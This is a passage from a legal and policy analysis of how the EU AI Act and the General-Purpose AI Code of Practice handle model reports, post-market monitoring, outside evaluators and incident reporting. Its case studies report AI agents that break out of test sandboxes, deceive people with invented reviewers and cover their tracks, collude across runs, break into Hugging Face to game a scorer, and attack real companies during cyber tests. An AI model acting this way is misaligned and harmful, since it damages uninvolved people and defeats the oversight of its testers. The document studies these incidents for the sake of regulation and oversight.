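Measure 7.7 also allows a signatory to deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late, which for M would be 22 September. But this allowance is meant to make it easier to place a model on the market, and M has been on the market since March. The allowance also applies only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay, with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. So even if the allowance did apply, the AI Office would receive those reasons, the most important part, on time.

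A finding about M can affect other models. Suppose the provider released a smaller model in May and skipped parts of its assessment because it was no more dangerous than M. If there are now reasonable grounds to believe that M's risks are not acceptable, M can no longer serve as the safe reference model. The provider then has six months to find another one or do the skipped work, which is a long time for a model whose only proof of safety was a comparison with M.

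### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, which has signed the Code, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

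In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

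This could oblige Anthropic to update a Model Report only if it already had one. A signatory owes the report when it places a model on the EU market, and Mythos Preview had probably not reached that market when AISI ran these tests. In April, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, questioned whether the EU had any authority over the model. A Commission spokesman said in May that the Commission had sought access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. On 28 May, Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials planned to ask Anthropic to make the model available in the EU, which suggests that it was not yet available there. By mid-June Anthropic had shared Mythos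 with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). It is debatable whether that counts as placing the model on the market.

Suppose, though, that the April version had been on the EU market with a Model Report. The rise from three successes to six is fairly weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction almost one time in five, by the same test that gave three in a hundred for M. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A new checkpoint also normally comes from further training, which the Code mentions as one cause of changed capabilities.

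The answer would then depend on Anthropic's justification. If it had argued that the model could not reliably carry out long attacks, the May result would have undermined that argument, which the April result had already weakened. If it had argued that the model was safe because only vetted organisations could use it, the higher success rate would have changed little. Anthropic could also have pointed out that AISI's networks had no active defenders, that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and that AISI drew conclusions only about small, weakly defended networks. On balance, if Anthropic had planned to offer the newer version to EU customers, it would have had to update the report first. A provider that sells a version able to complete an attack its predecessor could not should at least have to explain why its old reasons still hold.

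It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has sent the AI Office a Model Report on Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April that the AI Office was in dialogue with Anthropic under the Code, but it was unclear whether the dialogue covered Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra

Mythos Preview itself changed between tests, but with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the harness changed. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, much like a scaffold. ARC Prize, a foundation that develops tests of general reasoning, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

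ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result with the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, although the older model had used the standard harness.

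These scores would not have required an update to a Model Report. They were not discovered after release, since OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's praise for the model. Solving puzzle games also does not hurt anyone, although the Code lists the ability to learn new tasks and plan far ahead among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the scores helped explain Astra's risks, they belonged in its first Model Report, which must contain all relevant test results and describe how the testers elicited them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's report on Astra included either score, or which harness OpenAI used for its dangerous-capability tests.

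The choice of harness for those dangerous-capability tests matters more than the puzzle scores. Suppose a provider tests a model's hacking skills with a harness that keeps discarding the model's reasoning, and later learns that a better harness adds 37 percentage points on another long task. The provider then has reasonable grounds to doubt its old results and should at least repeat the hacking tests.

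Something similar had happened with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This finding came after the model's release, but OpenAI's products already had both settings enabled. If OpenAI's risk assessment had also used them, as the Code's elicitation standard would require, the low score came from a flaw in someone else's test and did not undermine the Model Report. If the assessment had not used them, OpenAI owed the AI Office an update.

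Outsiders can make the same kind of discovery. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the developers' harness achieved that score with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% before. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor describing its own product. If it is right, people outside Anthropic more than tripled a released model's score without changing its weights, much as the researchers did with M.

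### Who checks the provider's judgement

The main weakness of Measure 7.6 is that the provider decides whether a change is material and has commercial reasons to decide that it is not. A fixed rule, such as requiring an update whenever a score doubles, would remove this discretion but would work badly, because it would require an update for a rise from 1% to 2% but not for one from 55% to 95%.

The test is partly objective, though, because it refers to reasonable grounds. A provider that refuses to believe good evidence still fails it. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. Leaving M's report unchanged after the July result is surely a key decision. If the AI Office asks about it and the provider has no record of its reasons, the provider will find it hard to claim that it considered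 the matter properly.

Because of the safety margin, a provider may not have to update the report when a model proves more capable. Suppose M's provider had installed safeguards strong enough for a model that succeeds in 70% of runs. The July result then falls inside the margin, so the justification still holds and the discovery does not trigger an update. This is partly fair, because the provider had already taken suitable precautions. But the gap between the measured rate and the limit has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 10, and the AI Office would want to know that. It might not find out until the next six-monthly report, if there is one.

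A margin that the provider never states as a number is worse. OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what its model can do. That is sensible, but a provider that calls every result a lower bound can claim that it expected any higher result. The AI Office can prevent this by asking, when it reads the first Model Report, how high a score would change the provider's mind.

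Outsiders can do little of this checking, because Model Reports are mostly confidential. The AI Office receives them without redactions, except those required by national security laws, and must protect the information. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports and of updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs to give only a high-level description of the risk assessment results, so a summary for M could mention improved cyber capabilities without giving the figure of six in ten.

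Companies publish other documents that partly fill the gap. Anthropic lists system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests at release, and Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, a schedule close to the Code's. But it labels none of the listed documents as a summary of an EU Model Report, so readers cannot easily tell whether a given Risk Report reflects an update that Anthropic sent to the AI Office.

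The AI Office is in a much better position. Each Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An updated report must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them. The AI Office has also begun to use its power to demand information. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that it sent leading AI companies requests about their security practices on 24 August 2026. The AI Office could put similar questions to M's provider if the researchers published their result and no updated report arrived.

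It would first need to hear of such results, and outside testers do not always get access. AISI, which measured both versions of Mythos Preview, did not get to test its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

If only the provider's own staff know of M's new ability, the six-monthly report becomes the most important safeguard. It must include all test results relevant to M's systemic risks, even those the provider considers immaterial to its justification. A signatory would therefore have to disclose the six successes by 1 September. But this duty does not apply if the signatory is about to release a stronger model, which leading developers now do often.

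## Findings made by outsiders: the UK institute's tests of July 2026

Model M's provider learned from outside researchers what M could do. Similarly, in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI learned something about two of their own models from the UK's AISI, after a routine test of hacking skills went wrong.

### The July tests

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own over many steps) had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block hacking attempts.

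On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then found from the records that, since 25 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 had taken 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the other two in a single run.

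In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It invented people to vouch for the code and contacted real people to win them over. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A project maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left messages and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI has found no real-world harm but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

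None of this was a serious incident under Article 3(49), because it caused no harm. But unlike M's simulated attack, it was arguably a near miss. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have run on the computers of people who had nothing to do with the test. The Code lists near misses among the grounds for updating a Model Report.

AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. On the same day a second independent tester disclosed similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

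### What the tests show about the models on sale

AISI warns against reading too much into its results. Nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI cannot say how far the agents understood that the people were real. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

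The numbers are also a poor guide to how often the models behave like this. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), but the runs were not independent, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. In addition, most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

Still, a provider could not dismiss the results as an artefact of the set-up. Commercial agents normally have internet access, and Meta's Muse would be of little use without it. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. The lack of classifiers is a more serious difference. Classifiers might have stopped the agent when it first tried to write malicious code, but they might also have missed some of what followed, because a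 filter that looks for hacking is unlikely to stop a friendly message from an invented reviewer. AISI ran its tests with the classifiers off, so the results cannot settle this.

The finding also differs in kind from the one about M, which turned out to be better at something than its provider thought. Inventing a reviewer takes no rare skill, but AISI was surprised that a model did it unasked. In the Code's terms this is a propensity, and the Code lists propensities as well as capabilities among the possible sources of systemic risk. The propensities listed include a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for instance to deceive, as well as "lawlessness" and "colluding" with other AI models. Even if Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 could write a persuasive email, that would not answer AISI's finding.

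A signatory also could not answer that AISI had tested a different model from the one on sale. In the glossary of the Code's safety and security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, the word "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards. A result obtained with the classifiers off is therefore a result about the model. Its effect on the Model Report depends on what the provider had argued there. The result casts doubt on an argument that the model would not deceive people of its own accord, but it does not contradict an argument that classifiers would catch such behaviour, which somebody should now test.

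### What signatories must look for

AISI's report is public, but a provider still has to look for reports like it and act on them, and Measure 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to doing so. They must carry out post-market monitoring from the day they place a model on the market until they stop offering it. This means gathering information on the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects to find out whether its risks might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A signatory that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there too.

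These duties probably applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by July. It is less clear whether they applied to Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the model only to a limited number of approved users so, as with Mythos Preview, it is doubtful whether it had reached the EU market.

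The measure gives eleven example methods. Some collect information from people who use or encounter the model, through feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, talks with affected groups and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Others involve supporting independent research, setting up public leaderboards and community-run evaluations, or monitoring software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use. The rest draw mainly on the signatory's own records, such as privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, breaches of its usage rules, and the model's hidden reasoning.

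A signatory must "take into account" these methods but does not have to use them. Failing to run a bug bounty, for example, would not by itself breach the measure. The signatory's monitoring must still be "appropriate", though, and a signatory that used none of the eleven methods would have to explain what it did instead.

The choice of method matters a great deal for M. Nobody had used M in a real attack before 10 July, so logs of customers' requests would not have shown one. Watching software repositories might have found the new tool set, if its makers had published it, and a community-run evaluation might have tried it on M within days. Logs become more useful afterwards, because they can show whether customers have started to use M with the same tools.

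### The taskforce meeting of 17 July

Eleven days before AISI's alert, the AI Office discussed Measure 3.5 with the companies that must apply it. The discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which the European Commission says exists "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code". The taskforce dates from February 2026, when the Code had 29 signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

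At the taskforce's fourth meeting, the AI Office explained how signatories can analyse a model's use after release as part of post-market monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that this information can complement tests before release and help providers assess risks. The advice is sound, but records of use show only what customers have already tried. They help catch misuse but are poor at revealing an ability that nobody has used yet, so a provider still needs testers to find an ability like M's.

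The meeting also dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses in the signatories' safety frameworks. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, these clauses apply when a provider might change its approach to safety because competitors are deploying increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that signatories should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

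M's provider might well be tempted by such a clause. Suppose a competitor's model already completes the same simulated attack in seven runs out of ten. The provider could then argue that restricting M would protect nobody, because a criminal would use the other model. The argument has some merit, because the harm M adds depends on what else is available.

But the competitor can make the same argument by pointing to M. If the AI Office accepted it from both, two dangerous models would stay on sale. The provider would also need to know how well the competitor's safeguards work, and it usually does not. If the competitor's model can carry out an attack but refuses to do so for strangers, its presence on the market does not justify selling a model that will do it for anybody. The AI Office was right to keep the exception narrow, though much depends on what it will count as exceptional.

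### Access and protection for outside testers

Measure 3.5 also gives outsiders a way in. Signatories must provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" with adequate free access to:

- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards against that risk;
- the chains of thought of both, meaning the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, where these are available.

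Evaluators count as independent if they do not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management, and the signatory does not control their conclusions. The signatory may let them use the model over the internet, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It must publish suitable criteria for assessing evaluators' applications, and these may differ for access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

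AISI's configuration in July was close to that last version. The drafters evidently thought that testing a model without its filters is informative, so it would be awkward for a signatory to dismiss a result because the filters were off.

The access duty has an exception for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. This exception would cover the smaller model that M's provider released in May, until M lost its status as a reference model and possibly for six months after that.

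Once testing has begun, the Code also allows signatories to look at evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and bars them from training models on the test runs without permission. They may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission, access or use confidential user data unlawfully, or use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security. They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may not delay publication more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially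 increase the risk.

AISI's tests are a good example to check against these conditions. Its agents targeted real people, which surely posed some risk to public security. But AISI turned on the internet access deliberately for another purpose and did not intend the attacks, so an evaluator in its position should keep the protection.

The protection binds only the signatory, however. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and nothing in the Code would have stopped GitHub, the project's maintainers or a public prosecutor from acting. AISI is a government body and worked with GitHub to clean up, but a university laboratory whose agents did the same would have good reason to worry about such action. AISI has since decided that its staff must actively justify internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. Other testers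 would be wise to do the same, but those who cannot afford the monitoring will probably keep their agents offline and find out less.

It is also uncertain whom the promise protects. It refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those whom the signatory has let in under the same measure. If the researchers who tested M had opened an ordinary customer account, the provider could say that they broke its rules on hacking and close the account. They could reply that the Code, by its own terms, should be interpreted in the light of its purpose, and that punishing people who find dangers does not help anyone assess those dangers, but a cautious researcher would apply for access first.

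### From the researcher to the AI Office

Suppose that M's provider has signed the Code and given the researchers access as evaluators, and that they send it their result on 10 July. The provider must take the result into account in its monitoring. It repeats the tests, finds reasonable grounds to doubt its justification, and updates the Model Report, which reaches the AI Office by 1 September. But the researchers may publish once the 30 business days run out on 21 August, so the AI Office could learn about M from the press eleven days before the provider has to report the result. The provider might ask for a longer delay on the ground that publication would help attackers. That is a fair reason to delay publishing the tool set, but a weak one for the success rate.

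Outsiders' findings may go unreported, because neither the Act nor the Code obliges researchers to tell anyone what they find. Researchers might save a result for a conference or lose interest in it. They can write to the AI Office directly, but the right to complain under Article 89(2) belongs to companies that build on the model, so researchers have no similar claim to a hearing. A provider's disclosure procedure could also delay a report by forbidding evaluators to tell anybody before the publication date. The Code limits how long a provider can delay publication but does not address confidential letters to the regulator. The AI Office should object to any procedure that forbids such letters.

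If the AI Office hears of the result first, it can send it to the provider, which could then no longer claim to be unaware of it. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must take relevant information from the AI Office into account when it identifies a model's risks.

M's provider could still dispute the finding by pointing to the ten runs and the simulated network, just as Anthropic could point to AISI's faulty prompts. If the provider honestly concludes that its justification still holds, it need not update the report, and it may not report the finding for months. Even the next routine report might not contain it. Measure 7.4 requires a signatory to include available reports by the outside evaluators who took part in its own full assessment, but does not mention those who test the model after release. Measure 7.3 does require "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic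 risks". That wording is not limited to the provider's own tests, so the better reading is that it covers the researchers' result too, and that the provider should report the result along with its objections.

AISI raises a different difficulty because, as a foreign institute, it has no obligations to the EU. In its report, AISI lists GitHub and the GitHub users whom the agents had approached among those it informed. It also says that it is working with Anthropic and OpenAI and plans an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The report does not mention the European Commission, though AISI may have been in touch with it privately. Whether AISI told the Commission mattered little in August, because it published its findings, but would matter if it shared a result only with the provider.

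The Code contains one arrangement for passing on such information. Signatories must consider information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, whether they receive it directly or through public releases. The Code names as an example the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the UK and the EU joined as founding members in 2024. This arrangement passes information from the institutes to providers, but it does not require an institute to tell the AI Office anything.

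*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has called for national AI safety organisations to work together more closely. The EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argues for cooperation with the UK in particular. AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, but it has no enforcement powers. The EU has those powers but needs more of the kind of expertise that AISI has.

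### Whether providers control too much

All of this assumes that outsiders can test the model. Critics may object that providers decide who gets access, and recent experience gives them some support. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that the EU agency ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September, but did not receive Mythos 5 until the same month, five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April. CEPS wrote in June that Anthropic had already shared Mythos with the agency, but according to Clubic, Anthropic had by then only agreed in principle to do so.

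Neither case was clearly a breach of the Code. Access under Measure 3.5 begins only when a model is on the market. Before that, a signatory must normally involve independent evaluators in its full assessment, but it chooses them, and no particular institute has a right to be chosen. It may proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

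The terms that apply after release are better than the objection suggests. A signatory cannot threaten an evaluator with legal action to suppress an unwelcome result, and it cannot delay publication for more than about six weeks without an exceptional reason. The weakness is that the Code calls for an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figure, so a signatory could admit two friendly laboratories and call that adequate. The AI Office can at least check whether the selection criteria are public, and ask how many applicants the signatory turned away and why.

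How much the provider's control matters also depends on how it sells the model. Anybody with an account could have tried the new tool set on M without the provider's approval, although M's safeguards might have interfered. With a model like Mythos 5, which only approved users can reach, the provider also decides who can test it. Restricting access is a sensible way to keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it leaves fewer people who might discover that the model is more dangerous than its provider believes.

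## The Hugging Face break-in: incident reporting and unreleased models

As far as AISI knows, its agents harmed nobody. Two weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report this as a serious incident. They also disagree about whether the Act applies to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

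### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI was measuring hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. On 8 July, some agents reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

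The agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The break-in did not improve their scores.

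METR's account is independent, but it has limits. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR admits worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

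Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had misidentified as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's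 application and stopped once it identified the target as real. The earliest incidents dated from April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and by 30 July Anthropic had not managed to reach the third.

### What the companies told the Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission about Hugging Face on 20 or 21 July, because it did not know before then that its agents were involved. Anthropic must have done so between 23 July, when it began its review, and 30 July, when it published the results. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. They could not force either company to answer, because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, as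 Tech Policy Press pointed out.

The AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office was still asking about the incidents in November.

A company may report an event that it has no duty to report. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a different event, its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary on a consultancy's website, doubts that the event met the Act's definition. The Commission did not say under which provision OpenAI had filed the report. OpenAI had reasons to report a doubtful case, since under the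 Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the company had just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more.

But voluntary disclosure is unreliable, so it matters whether the Act compels a report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

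### Whether the break-in was a serious incident

In an article for the legal website Lawfare, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI's case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident.

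The break-in had a victim, unlike Model M's test result, but Article 3(49) lists only certain kinds of harm. Nobody died or fell ill, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The two remaining possibilities are serious harm to property and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

There is a reasonable case that the break-in harmed property. The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and modified a private code repository, and the company had to spend money containing the intrusion, reconstructing what had happened and replacing stolen credentials. But copying a file leaves the owner with the original, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat the cost of cleaning up as harm to property, let alone serious harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observes that many of the definition's terms are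 vague or undefined.

EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right, so the argument from fundamental rights holds only if the stolen data included personal information about people whom EU law protects. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. Even if this one did, the argument also depends on somebody having infringed an obligation. A company can suffer a break-in even if its security satisfied the law, and OpenAI would deny that its agents' unintended actions put it in breach of data protection law.

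On the Act's wording alone, the argument from property is the better one, but a court could easily reject it. A similar incident might not be reportable, because the provider's duty to report would depend on what the agents happened to find. If the same agents had broken into a server that held only copies of public files, they would have been just as dangerous, but it would be hard to name any serious harm.

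The Commission has tried to reduce this uncertainty. Fischer and Presta note that its guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. If a provider refused to report a breach that had caused none of the listed harms, the Commission would find little support in the text of Article 3(49).

### What the Code adds

The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is more specific than the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the deadlines in its Commitment 9, and comparing them with the Act's definition reveals a mismatch:

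| Type of event | Initial report due within | Does Article 3(49) list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

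A signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only if a breach also causes one of the harms in the Act. The drafters probably considered a serious breach a serious incident in itself, as the Commission does. A signatory that wants to rely on the Code should follow that reading. The entry does not bind companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

If the five days run from when a provider learns its model was involved, OpenAI had until 25 July and Anthropic until 29 July. OpenAI gave notice in time if the officials' account is right. Anthropic either met its deadline or missed it by a day.

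The initial report must describe, as far as the provider knows, the model, the harm, the chain of events, the available evidence and the provider's response. Updates are due every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The provider must also analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office can quickly learn a lot about a model's abilities from these reports. A signatory has five days to report a serious breach, whereas M's provider could take 53 days to send its updated Model Report without missing a firm deadline.

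The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis points to two measures besides the update test for Model Reports in Measure 7.6. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Under Measure 2.1, it uses information about them to identify risks. A serious incident report must also include relevant patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. None of these provisions requires a report for a near miss alone.

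The dispute over the definition of a serious incident therefore hardly matters for the Model Report. The agents obtained Hugging Face's production credentials and administrator-level access to parts of its systems, which they could have used to do far worse damage. If the break-in was not a serious incident, it was surely a near miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it, so OpenAI had to consider whether its reasons for thinking that model safe still held.

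OpenAI could reply that they did, because its commercial products have safeguards that the test lacked. According to its technical report, those safeguards would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. Anthropic likewise writes that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. If the Model Reports relied on such safeguards, the incidents may not have undermined those reports. But each company is vouching for its own product, and METR did not set out to verify the claims in OpenAI's report. The AI Office should ask for the test results behind these claims.

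### Whether the Act covers models that nobody has released

OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that a small number of its staff used and that it did not intend to release to the public. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part. Its agents repeated one of the attacks on a different Hugging Face server and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

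Lawyers say that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of reach, as Constantin reports from the Euronews article. The headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the dispute the first test of the rules' enforcement. Three provisions support the lawyers' view:

- Article 2(6) excludes models that somebody has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
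- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it comes to market, but not testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they come to market.

The exemptions for work done before release do not help OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market when it was tested in July. The test took place inside the company with the classifiers off, but Article 2(8) does not exempt internal tests of a product already on sale. The AI Office can therefore ask OpenAI how it contains its agents without first proving that the Act covers unreleased models.

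The AI Act's research exceptions do help OpenAI with the internal model. OpenAI (2026) called it an "internal-only research prototype" in a public update of 28 July, which closely matches the exception in Article 3(63). Article 2(6) is a weaker defence because it requires scientific research to be the sole purpose, and a company that trains a model to be more persistent and to work better in groups presumably hopes to use the results in products.

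The Act's wording favours OpenAI, though the Commission might argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents reached Hugging Face. The Act uses that term for a trial that somebody deliberately conducts outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant its sandbox to be closed. This reading is uncomfortable because it lets a company keep an exemption for laboratory work after the experiment has left the laboratory.

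The best argument for including the internal model is that Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its placing on the market or use. A break-in by a model under development seems a clear example. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission named loss of control and cyber offence on 31 July among the systemic risks that the rules address. Under Recital 97, the rules for models should not apply to some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

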